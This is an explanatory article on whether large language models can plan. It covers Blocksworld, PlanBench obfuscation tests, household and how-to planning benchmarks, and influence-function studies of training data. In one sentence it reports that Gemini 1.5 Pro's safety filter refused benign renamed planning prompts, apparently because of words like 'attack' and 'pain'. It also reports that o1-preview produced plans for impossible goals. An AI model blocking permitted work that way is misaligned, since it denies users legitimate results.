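# Where Large Language Models Can and Cannot Plan: Written Procedures, Unnoticed Errors and World Models

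## What does it mean for a language model to plan?

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to one where some goal holds. Researchers have written planning programs since at least 1971 and have used them for robots, deliveries and factory lines. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and anyone can ask one in ordinary language for a plan, such as how to spend a week in Lisbon, organize a wedding or move a company's files to a new server. The response usually reads well, but since 2022 researchers have argued over whether the model is really planning. The answer depends on what counts as a plan and what makes one correct.

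### States, actions and valid plans

Planning researchers describe a task in terms of states, actions and a goal. A state is the set of facts that matter to the task and are true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can be taken, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state. The goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions are true when the action is taken and the goal is met after the last action.

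Planning tasks are usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a competition between planning programs. A PDDL description has two files, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) explain in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The domain file contains what stays the same across tasks, such as the rule that a truck can drive between connected cities. The task file lists the specific truck and package, where they start, and the goal of getting the package to London.

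The field's favourite toy domain is Blocksworld, in which a single hand moves blocks between a table and stacks. Lecture notes from UMBC, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, list its four actions: pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another, and unstack one from another. A block is "clear" when nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. Here is the unstack action in PDDL, following the definition that Bundy and Zimmer give in *AI2 Module 4 Tutorial 4*, a set of worked answers for a course at the University of Edinburgh:

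```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

The hand can take x off y only if x is on y, nothing is on top of x, and the hand is free. Afterwards, the hand holds x, and y is clear.

### Three blocks

Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, written in lecture notes from Cardiff University as two facts, ON(A,B) and ON(B,C). A plan can reach this goal in six actions.

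| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | C is on A; A and B are on the table; B and C are clear; the hand is empty |
| 1. Unstack C from A | C is on A; C is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds C; A and B are on the table; A and B are clear |
| 2. Put C down | The hand holds C | A, B and C are on the table; all are clear; the hand is empty |
| 3. Pick up B | B is on the table; B is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds B; A and C are on the table; A and C are clear |
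| 4. Stack B on C | The hand holds B; C is clear | B is on C; A and C are on the table; A and B are clear; the hand is empty |
| 5. Pick up A | A is on the table; A is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds A; B is on C; C is on the table; B is clear |
| 6. Stack A on B | The hand holds A; B is clear | A is on B; B is on C; C is on the table; A is clear; the hand is empty |

A shorter plan is to pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. It builds the tower from the bottom up, ends with the right action, and consists of the last four steps of the valid plan. The first two steps work because B and C are both clear at the start. But C is still on A, so by the third step A is at the bottom of a three-block pile. The plan fails there because a block must be clear to be picked up. This is a bogus plan, one that reads as sensible but would fail if carried out. A reader who checks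 only whether each step sounds reasonable will miss the error, because it depends on the state of the blocks, which the plan's text doesn't describe.

This task is called the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who first described it. It is difficult because the two halves of the goal interfere with each other. Bundy and Zimmer solve each half alone. Their plan for getting A on B is to unstack C, put it down, pick up A and stack it on B. Their plan for getting B on C is to pick up B and stack it on C. Each plan is valid for its half, but joining them end to end fails in either order. If the plan for A runs first, A is on top of B when B has to be picked up. If the plan for B runs first, B is on top of C when C has to be moved off A. The six-action plan works because it carries out the B plan in the middle of the A plan, after C is put down. STRIPS, the 1971 planner whose notation PDDL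 grew out of, could not find interleaved plans of this sort, as Bundy and Zimmer note, but later planners can.

A valid plan doesn't have to be short. Cardiff University's *Blocks World* gets the six-action plan by shortening a ten-step one, in which the hand puts A on B too early and has to take it off again. The ten-step plan is still valid because it reaches the goal. Most tests of language models accept any valid plan, even if it has unnecessary steps.

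### How a classical planner finds a plan

A classical planner is a program that searches for a valid plan from a PDDL description, using no learned knowledge of language. In its simplest form, it starts from the initial state, lists every action whose preconditions hold, computes the state each would produce, and repeats this from each new state until one satisfies the goal. At the start of the three-block task, only two actions are possible: unstacking C and picking up B. The whole task has 22 states, 13 with the hand empty and 9 with a block in it, so a program can check them all quickly. But ten blocks can be arranged in nearly 59 million ways, so practical planners use heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal, to choose which states to explore first.

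Researchers want two guarantees from such a program. It is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Completeness often assumes more time and memory than is available. Corrêa and colleagues gave three strong planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task on a hard set of problems, and each left more than a third unsolved. Soundness guarantees only that a plan is valid under the description in the domain file. If that file leaves out fuel, the planner can return a valid plan in which a real truck would run out of fuel.

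Checking a plan is much less work than finding one. A validator is a program that executes a plan step by step against the formal rules and reports whether it is valid. For the three-block plan, it checks the preconditions of six actions and then the goal. The standard validator, VAL, would stop the four-step plan at "pick up A".

### How a language model produces one

A language model writes its plan one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network takes in the request and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Suppose a model has written "unstack C from A, put C down, pick up". The next token will be A or B, and the choice determines whether the next step is correct. No separate step in this loop looks up preconditions or records where the blocks are. Any such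 checking or tracking would have to happen in the network's internal calculations, and the finished plan doesn't show whether it did.

Before it states a plan, a model can reason in writing about where each block is, what is in the way and what an action would change. That text becomes part of the input for every later token, so a model that has written "A is now clear" can use the fact without deriving it again. It can also write down an action, note that a precondition fails and try something else. This begins to resemble search, though the states it writes down may be wrong. A reasoning model is a language model trained to reason this way at length. When Corrêa and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro planning tasks with scrambled names, its reasoning sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens.

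The same researchers read Gemini's reasoning on Blocksworld and often found the well-known strategy of moving every block to the table and then building the goal from scratch. On the three-block task, this strategy produces exactly the six-action plan. It also avoids the conflict between the two halves of the goal, because no block is in another's way once building starts. Whether this counts as planning or as using a good recipe is open to question.

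With or without written reasoning, a language model is neither sound nor complete. It can produce invalid plans, and it can fail to find a plan when one exists. Corrêa and colleagues caught the invalid plans by running every plan through the validator VAL, but validation does not help when the model fails to find a valid plan.

### Recalling, adapting and finding

People use "planning" for several activities that require quite different abilities, and much of the argument about whether language models can plan comes from confusing these activities.

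The least demanding of these is recalling a written procedure, which is a description of how to do a task, such as a recipe or a how-to page. This doesn't require knowing why the steps come in that order. A language model may well solve the three-block task this way. Universities have published the solution move by move on the open web, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the model did more than recall text it had seen.

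Adapting a procedure means keeping most of it and changing what does not fit, as when a cook without an oven alters a recipe or a traveller with three days shortens a five-day itinerary. Most of what people ask language models to do is probably of this sort. A change in one place can break a precondition elsewhere. For example, the traveller might move a museum visit to Monday, when the museum is shut.

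Finding a plan from the rules alone means working it out from the actions, their preconditions and effects, a starting state and a goal, without using an earlier solution. A classical planner always plans this way, even for tasks whose solutions are in textbooks.

A finished plan does not show whether a language model produced it by reasoning or by recall. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) compares this problem to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidate who heard it may have had to work out the answer, but a correct answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. A language model's training data may include nearly all of those lists.

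### World models

A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what its actions would do to the state. In Blocksworld, it would have to encode which block rests on which. When the hand lifts C off A, it would have to register that A is now clear, the hand is no longer free, and B has not moved. A classical planner has a world model because someone wrote one in the domain file. A language model would have to form one during training, in the network's internal activity, and researchers have found evidence both for and against this. Having a world model is different from being able to state the rules. A language model might correctly answer that a block must be clear before the hand can lift it, and still write a plan that lifts A from under C.

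### The view under test

Many people believe that language models can set out the steps of tasks whose procedures are well described online, that their plans can be wrong without anyone noticing, and that they make these errors because they have no world model.

Kambhampati made the fullest case for the first two claims in a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, which appeared in revised form a year later. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so Kambhampati treats it as an enormous n-gram model, the older technique of guessing the next word from the last few. The model rebuilds a probable continuation word by word, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. Kambhampati calls this "approximate retrieval". Because the model recombines text, it can produce passages that nobody has written before, but it can also garble passages that appeared many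 times in its training data. Kambhampati sees nothing in this process equivalent to the search that planning often requires.

Kambhampati explains why the plans look so good by dividing planning into two parts. One is knowledge of the domain, which includes the actions, what they require and change, standard recipes and past cases. The other is assembling that knowledge into a plan that someone can execute, which means handling interference between subgoals, such as the two halves of the three-block goal. Kambhampati accepts that language models have much of the knowledge but argues that they cannot do the assembly. This failure goes unnoticed in a "wedding plan" that nobody intends to follow exactly. Where subgoals interact, the plan still looks reasonable to a lay reader but fails when someone carries it out. Kambhampati gives the example of a wave of travel guidebooks, mostly extracted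 from language models, that disappointed buyers who expected usable plans.

Kambhampati also discounts some apparent successes. Further training on solved planning problems may raise a model's score, but he argues that it only turns more of the task into retrieval. A person who keeps prompting a model until the plan is right may be the one doing the planning. Similarly, the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from questioners who had done it themselves. The caution about prompting is sound, but the claim about training is harder to assess, because if every improvement counts as better retrieval, no result could count against it. Testing it requires a task on which retrieval and planning would produce different results. Kambhampati's group created one through obfuscation, which replaces the meaningful names in a task with meaningless ones and leaves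 its structure unchanged. This doesn't affect classical planners, but GPT-4's already modest results collapsed.

The n-gram comparison is the weaker part of the case. It describes what goes into a language model and what comes out, but does not explain how the network gets from one to the other. By Kambhampati's own estimate, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, would be roughly a 3,001-gram model. Hardly any run of 3,000 tokens occurs twice, so the network must be doing something more general than looking up what came next last time. As The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* explains, predicting text is also only the first step in training, and developers then train the model to follow instructions. Reasoning models get further training on problems that take several steps to solve.

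The claim about world models has a different source. Kambhampati argues that language models do not search, but they could still know a fair amount about what actions do. The same article recommends using them to produce approximate models of how a domain works, which people can correct and give to a proper planner. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters* that other kinds of AI systems can simulate the future, but that no amount of size or training will give a language model true planning, because its architecture is static and runs in one direction, with no way to iterate or explore new possibilities on demand. That description is accurate for a single pass through the network but less accurate for a model that writes out its reasoning, since each token it produces becomes input for the next, and a few thousand tokens allow a lot of iteration.

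The two diagnoses would call for different remedies. A system with a good world model but no search could predict what would happen if someone lifted B, but it wouldn't go on to consider C. If a system searched with a faulty world model, it would work through the possibilities but mispredict their results, so its plan could fail when carried out. Parts of the view are also out of date, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the planning tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues than the best classical planner did.

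## How well do models set out the steps of tasks people have written about?

The first part of the view is that language models can set out the steps of a task that is well described online. Researchers tested this on household tasks in 2022, and human readers approved far more of the plans than a simulator could execute. Models have since become much better at writing instructions, but it is harder to establish how much of this ability comes from the procedures in their training text.

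### Household plans in 2022

Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, asked several models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, to plan 88 household tasks such as "make breakfast". The models had no special training for this and saw one worked example for a different task. Ten people then answered yes or no to whether the steps would complete each task, and the share of yes answers was the correctness score.

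The other score, executability, came from VirtualHome, a simulated house whose occupant can perform 42 basic actions, such as walking or opening things. A plan was executable if the simulator could match each step to an allowed action and a known object, and if each step's preconditions held when the occupant reached it. A plan to wander around the house is executable but achieves nothing, while a sensible plan for getting a glass of milk can fail to be executable because it leaves out opening the fridge.

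| Source of the plans | Correctness | Executability |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-3, in its own words | 78% | 8% |
| GPT-3, translated into allowed steps | 66% | 73% |
| Codex, in its own words | 65% | 18% |
| Codex, translated into allowed steps | 55% | 79% |

Readers scored GPT-3's plans higher for correctness than plans written by people, though the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The people had also worked in a graphical interface that limited them to the simulator's actions, which may have made their plans look incomplete. Despite their high scores, GPT-3's plans ran in the simulator only 8% of the time.

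Many of these failures came from wording. A model might write "microwave the chocolate milk", which VirtualHome could not match to an action and an object, or "open TV" where it needed "switch on TV". A person would understand both, so the 8% doesn't mean that 92% of GPT-3's plans would fail in a real house. High scores could be misleading too. The largest version of GPT-2, an older and weaker model, reached 39%, mostly by repeating the example plan instead of answering the question.

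To fix the vocabulary, Huang and colleagues translated each step GPT-3 proposed into one that VirtualHome allowed. They used a second language model to turn each of the 47,522 allowed steps into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When GPT-3 proposed a step, their program looked for the allowed step with the closest vector, also taking into account the probability GPT-3 had assigned to the proposal. The program added the allowed step to the plan before GPT-3 wrote the next one, so that later steps built on something the simulated occupant could do. The researchers also replaced the fixed example with the most similar task from a bank of 204.

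Translating GPT-3's steps into allowed ones raised executability from 8% to 73%, but correctness fell by 12 points. Some of GPT-3's steps combined several actions, such as brushing teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste, and no single allowed step covered them. Other plans stopped too early, partly because VirtualHome lacked an action that the task needed. The translation never checked preconditions, so the large gain in executability suggests that most of the original failures were about wording. About a quarter of the translated plans still didn't run, even though every step was allowed, and those failures look more like planning errors.

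A real robot may be unable to carry out an allowed step at that moment. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system for a robot in an office kitchen. A language model on its own, asked to help with a spilled drink, might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which the kitchen may not have and the robot can't use. SayCan chooses from a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge", using two probabilities for each. The language model supplies the probability that the skill is the right next step for the instruction. A separate network, trained on the robot's successes and failures, uses the camera image to estimate the probability that the skill would succeed if the robot tried it now. The robot performs the skill with the highest product of the two, and the process repeats until the highest-scoring option is "done".

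Suppose someone asks a robot for an apple, and the language model gives "pick up the apple" a probability of 0.6 and "find an apple" 0.3. If no apple is in view, the chances of success might be 0.1 for picking it up and 0.9 for finding one. Multiplying the two numbers for each action gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple first.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions using PaLM, a Google language model. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions and the robot carried out 74%. In a real kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. When the researchers removed the estimates of success, SayCan chose a suitable sequence for 67% of the instructions in the mock kitchen.

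The estimates mattered most when the robot started partway through a task. The right first step for "put the coke on the counter" depends on whether the robot is already holding the can. On such instructions, the planning rate was 64% with the estimates and 18% without them. PaLM received no information about the kitchen beyond the instruction and the steps so far, so the 18% is poor evidence that it lacked a world model. It does show that a standard procedure is of little use without knowledge of the current state. But Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of SayCan's errors to PaLM itself, which tended to end long tasks early, for example after fetching one of two objects.

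### How-to guides in 2026

GPT-3 and PaLM are long out of date. Newer tests cover a much wider range of tasks, but researchers usually can't run the plans, since there is no simulator for selling a flat or training a dog. Instead, they use another language model to evaluate each plan.

Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, extracted 351,000 procedures from web pages and set aside 7,000 for testing, across 14 topics including cooking, law and electronics. The model being tested receives a goal, a list of resources and the number of steps, and writes one short sentence per step. A judging model compares these steps with the original procedure and checks for a critical failure, meaning an omission or error that would prevent the goal from being reached or make the instructions unusable. The judging model's verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators on 80.5% of 200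 sampled plans.

GPT-5 avoided critical failures in 68% of its plans, Claude Opus 4.5 in 64% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56%. One failed plan was for selling a share in a jointly owned flat. In the original procedure, the seller notifies the other owners and then waits 30 days in case they want to buy. The model's plan left out the wait, though each of its steps sounded like something a lawyer would recommend. Plans for longer procedures failed more often, with each extra step cutting GPT-5's odds of success by about 15% and those of a small open model by 24%.

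A more recent test, *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used 6,885 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow and a similar judging method. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, wrote valid plans for 92% of them. The two tests' scores aren't directly comparable, because the procedures and the instructions to the models differed. Nobody carried out the plans in either test, and the SIMMER study found that recipe plans in particular often contain hidden errors. Still, the first part of the view looks right for ordinary tasks, since a current model can usually write sensible instructions for something wikiHow covers.

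The same model did worse when Rahmani and colleagues gave it all the correct steps in shuffled order and asked it to sort them. It recovered the exact original order for 63% of procedures, and for only 33% of those with nine or more steps. They ran the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its extended reasoning, which may have lowered the score. Some of the errors are harmless, since it rarely matters whether salt or pepper goes in first. The exact-match score doesn't distinguish these from mistakes in the order of steps that depend on each other, which make a procedure useless.

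### What models take from written procedures

The best evidence on how models use written procedures comes from mathematics. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced models' answers back to documents in their training text. In principle, one could delete a document, train the model again and see whether the answer became less likely. That is hopeless for millions of documents, so they used influence functions, which estimate the result without retraining:

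```
influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)
```

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L(x, θ) measures how badly the model predicts document x, and f(θ) measures how probable the model makes the answer. The symbol ∇ marks a gradient, the direction in parameter space that would increase a quantity fastest. H is a matrix describing how the total training error curves as the parameters change. Its inverse converts the gradient for one document into an estimate of how the parameters would have changed if that document had been given more weight in training. The document has a high score if that change would have made the answer more probable. H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it.

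The study used two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million training documents for each of 80 questions per model. Half the questions were about facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The rest required simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points or solving a linear equation.

The answers to 55% of the factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents for the smaller model, and 30% for the larger one. For the questions that needed working out, the figures were 7% and zero. Ruis and colleagues did find documents in the sample containing the results of individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents had not ranked near the top.

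The documents that did rank highly often contained worked solutions to similar problems with other numbers, or gave the method as a formula or code. For the larger model, explanations of how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas documents that helped with one fact mostly didn't help with other facts.

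These models seem to have learned a method from many documents and applied it to new numbers. If they had copied their answers, they would have depended on pages containing those answers. If they had reasoned from scratch, worked examples of the same method shouldn't have mattered so much. If planning works the same way, a model's plan for a stew might draw on what thousands of recipes have in common rather than on any single recipe. That is an extrapolation, though, since the slope formula works on almost any pair of points, while the right steps for dinner depend on what is in the kitchen.

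The method is also open to doubt because Ruis and colleagues could search only a sample of the training text and may have missed the documents that mattered most. They think this is unlikely, given how relevant the documents they found were, and they accept that models do sometimes retrieve answers. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of influence functions, objects that earlier work of this kind did not explicitly verify that high-scoring documents had the properties relevant to the model's behaviour. Ruis and colleagues had partly addressed this by reading many of the top documents. In a side experiment, they also found that removing high-scoring documents from a model's fine-tuning data reduced its accuracy more than removing the same number at random. But that experiment covered a small later stage of training, so the objection still partly applies to the main result.

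### Do models plan better when the procedure is common?

If models recalled their plans, they should plan better for procedures they had seen more often. This pattern does hold for facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model gets it right.

Chang and colleagues ran a similar test for procedures. They continued training two versions of OLMo 3, an open model, on text in which certain how-to pages appeared between zero and ten times, then asked the models for plans for the tasks on those pages. Perplexity in the table is roughly the number of likely next tokens at each point in the page, so a value near 1 means that the model can almost recite the text.

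| Copies of the page in the added training | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model: perplexity | 10.4 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 7B model: plans without a critical failure | 14.0% | 17.3% | 15.8% | 15.7% | 16.5% |
| 32B model: perplexity | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 32B model: plans without a critical failure | 33.3% | 39.3% | 39.4% | 38.1% | 37.9% |

After training on ten copies of the pages, the smaller model had nearly memorized them, but more than four in five of its plans for the same tasks still failed. Any benefit came from the first copy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a plan is a garbled memory of a page, because better memory should then have produced better plans.

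However, the experiment varied only the number of copies of one page, not the number of pages that describe the same procedure. A model trained without a particular page on glazed nuts had probably been trained on others. How common a procedure is across the whole web could therefore matter much more than the table suggests.

Some evidence suggests that memorization helps. Rahmani and colleagues built a second test from 214 procedures in wikiHow articles created in 2026, after the release of 11 of their 12 models. With topic and length matched, the share of valid plans was on average 16 percentage points lower than on the older articles, and it fell in all 14 set-ups. The models were about as good as before at identifying missing or wrong steps. Rahmani and colleagues don't regard the drop as proof of memorization, because the new set is small and its goals are worded more briefly. The newer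 tasks may also be rarer, but there is no direct count to confirm this.

 wikiHow had probably covered most common tasks long before 2026, so its newer articles may describe less common ones. In that case the drop would reflect how much people had written about each task, which is what the view predicts, even if the models had never memorized a page.

Chang and colleagues' training experiments suggest that initial training gives a model knowledge it can't fully use until later training rewards it for plans that work. Training an already instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 100,000 written procedures lowered its score by about 3 points, while rewarding the same model for plans without critical failures raised its score by 10. The researchers also applied one training recipe to versions of a model saved at different stages of its initial training. The reward stage added about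 4 points to the version that was a tenth of the way through and 20 points to the version that had finished.

### Reuse and recall

People also plan mostly by reusing procedures they know. A cook follows a recipe, written or remembered, and a removal firm loads a van the way it has loaded others. If reuse doesn't count as planning, most human planning doesn't count either. The household experiment gives this objection some support. People wrote plans for VirtualHome without seeing the house, and other people accepted those plans about as often as they accepted GPT-3's.

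Reuse is not a defect in itself, as the objection says, but people can often tell when a procedure doesn't fit and change it. A baker has to know why dough rests, not just the recipe, to judge whether to skip the rest on a cold day. To separate good reuse from mere recall, a test has to change something the standard procedure relies on. A model that reuses the procedure well will change every step affected, including later ones, and leave the others alone. A model that merely recalls the procedure will return the usual version, or change one line and leave in a later step whose precondition is no longer met.

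Models may also fail to recognize what a step is for and leave out an essential one. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of making cake flour from ordinary flour, which involves replacing two tablespoons of the flour with cornstarch and then sifting. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote a plan that sifts the flour repeatedly but never adds the cornstarch. In another test, they replaced one step of a correct procedure with a step from a different procedure on a similar topic. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the substituted step 67% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did so 71% of the time, although it wrote fewer valid plans, so writing a procedure and checking one appear to be partly separate skills.

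*MEMORA* (2026) compares tasks that match a stored example with tasks that require combining several, using models with access to a memory built from first-person videos. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, planned best with a memory of individual episodes when an earlier episode matched the task. When none did, it planned better with a memory that also contained general knowledge drawn from many episodes. This fits the mathematics study, where methods carried over to new problems but individual answers did not.

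Reuse can be much shallower than that. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) reports that the performance of a model fine-tuned on ten formal planning domains fell by more than 10% when names or notation changed but the tasks stayed the same. The model had mainly learned patterns specific to those domains. It has 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the models most people use.

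## Do models still plan when the task is put in unfamiliar terms?

Researchers rename everything in a task, a method called obfuscation, to test whether a model is planning from the rules or recalling a familiar solution. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of a set of small block-stacking tasks, but almost none when they were given new names. On a much harder test of the same kind, the more recent Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 6% lower with the new names.

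### Why new names should make no difference

The best-known disguise comes from *PlanBench*, by Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), a set of planning tests that the group first released in 2022. It swaps the terms of Blocksworld for unrelated English words. Under the new names, the rule for unstacking one block from another looks like this:

```
(:action feast
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (craves ?x ?y) (province ?x) (harmony))
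  :effect (and (pain ?x) (province ?y)
               (not (craves ?x ?y)) (not (province ?x))
               (not (harmony))))
```

In the renamed task, unstacking is called "feast", picking up is "attack", putting down is "succumb" and stacking is "overcome". A block that rests on another "craves" it, a clear block has "province", a held block has "pain", and "harmony" means that the hand is empty. The six-action solution to the three-block task now reads: feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B. A validator would accept this plan because only the names have changed.

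A classical planner uses names only as labels. It checks whether the labels in an action's precondition match those in the current state, so renaming everything consistently doesn't change the matches. Drew McDermott put disguised domains into the 1998 planning competition to check that the competing programs could handle any domain, according to Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). *GADAR* (2026), a planner that learns from solved examples, is also unaffected by renaming, by design. Its developers run an automatic test that renames a task and confirms that the numbers going into the network stay identical.

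Renaming the actions in a planning problem can change how well a language model solves it, because the model reads the names as words. In ordinary text, someone who picks something up is then usually holding it, so a model can write a sensible next step without consulting the rules. If "pick up" is renamed "attack", only the rules in the prompt explain what the action does. If the model's score then falls, it had been relying on the original names.

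The size of the fall in performance is harder to interpret. Misleading names remove helpful cues and also add work, because the solver has to keep ignoring what "attack" normally means. Random strings mislead less, but each takes up many tokens, and one wrong character makes an action invalid. A large fall can therefore exaggerate how much a model relied on the original names. A small fall can also mislead if the model recognizes the task despite the new names and recalls a known method for it.

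### GPT-4 and the human baseline

PlanBench has 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks and shortest solutions of 2 to 16 steps. In the main version, the prompt contains a plain English description of the actions and their restrictions, one solved example, and a new task for which the model must write a plan. A program translates the model's plan into PDDL, and VAL checks it.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the ordinary tasks, the version with misleading words, and a third version with random strings of letters and digits. The table shows how many of the 600 tasks it solved in each version.

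| Prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| No example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| One example with the state written out at each step | 214 | 54 | not tested |

Given one example, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the tasks when they used ordinary names but 4.3% when they used misleading words. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its planning was probably pattern matching, since changing the names shouldn't affect reasoning. This fits Kambhampati's view that language models do approximate retrieval. But GPT-4 also failed about two-thirds of the tasks with ordinary names, so it planned poorly even when the wording was familiar.

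GPT-4's trouble with the disguised tasks apparently came only partly from not knowing what the new words stood for. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this by including a full translation in the prompt, explaining for instance that "harmony" meant an empty hand. GPT-4 could translate between notations and solve a third of the ordinary tasks, so it should have solved about a third of the disguised ones if it could translate the problem, solve it and translate the answer back. It solved 10%, which suggests that it also struggled to carry out several operations in sequence.

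Other parts of PlanBench revealed weaknesses unrelated to names. In one, the prompt contained a task and its correct plan, followed by the same task with its goals in a different order. GPT-4 could have copied the plan, but Valmeekam and colleagues found that it gave a wrong one 23% of the time. When they gave it a starting state and a series of valid actions, it predicted the final state correctly only 32% of the time.

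People did better. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 participants an example and then one ordinary Blocksworld task each, drawn at random from the same 600. Thirty-nine participants (78%) wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. According to the appendix to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, the other 11 all wrote plans that broke a rule partway through. In a second group of 49 people, 10 failed in the same way.

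There is much less evidence on how people handle disguised tasks. The talk *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) described a preliminary study in which five people each tried one. They received $10 for taking part and another $15 if their plan worked, and all five succeeded. Kambhampati takes this to mean that people can reason through such a task if they are motivated to. Five successes out of five could occur even if the true success rate were not much more than half, so this is weak evidence that renaming doesn't affect people. However, their true rate is unlikely to be as low as GPT-4's.

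For a while, newer models improved only on the ordinary tasks. By September 2024 the best of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of tasks with ordinary names and 0.8% with misleading ones when the prompt gave no example. None of the conventional models that Valmeekam and colleagues tested reached 5% with misleading names. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score because it did not respond after its safety filter rated the prompt as possibly dangerous, presumably due to words like "attack" and "pain".

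### o1-preview and the effect of written reasoning

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, that same month, and Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within about a week. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 78% for people. With misleading words it solved 52.8%. The researchers also made a new disguise from random strings, in case o1-preview had seen the published one during training, and it solved 37.3% of those tasks. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a fuller study by the same group, reports a similar pattern in a second domain, where o1-preview's score fell from 94% to 52%.

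o1-preview struggled more with longer plans than with disguised names. The researchers wrote 110 tasks that used ordinary names, had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps each. The model solved 23.6% of them, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. This early version seemed to have a limit on how much it could reason about each task, which may have lowered its score.

o1-preview was also poor at recognizing when no plan could work. The researchers added an impossible goal to 100 ordinary tasks. In 27 cases the model correctly said there was no solution, but in 54 it wrote out a full plan anyway, and in the other 19 it returned an empty plan without explanation. When the task's terms were replaced with random strings, it wrote a full plan for 79% of the impossible tasks and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible, a mistake that earlier models almost never made.

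Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 tasks, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, solved all the ordinary and disguised tasks on a personal computer, taking about a quarter of a second for each.

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied the internal activity of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to find out why writing out its reasoning helps a model with unfamiliar names. They gave it 300 four-block tasks under the ordinary names and under 15 different disguises. It solved 96% with the ordinary names and 35% with the standard disguise. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a conventional model of the same size and family, solved 38% with the ordinary names and none with the standard disguise.

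Each time QwQ wrote the name of an action, the researchers recorded the network's activity as a vector. They then compared the vectors for the same action under different names, such as "attack" in one renamed version of the task and its counterpart in another. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens of reasoning, these vectors became more alike, while those for different actions moved apart. The model seemed to be replacing each word's everyday meaning with its role in the task.

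To check whether this change mattered, Kharlapenko and colleagues took vectors from late in successful solutions and inserted them early in other attempts. Accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. QwQ's base model, which had no reasoning training, showed nearly the same change when it processed QwQ's written reasoning. So an ordinary language model can apparently also relearn a word from context, but it doesn't write enough text to do so. QwQ's successful solutions to disguised tasks were usually 15,000 to 20,000 tokens long.

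### New tasks in eight domains

PlanBench is now nearly solved. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, averaged about 97% on four PlanBench task sets, including two that disguise the task in unfamiliar terms.

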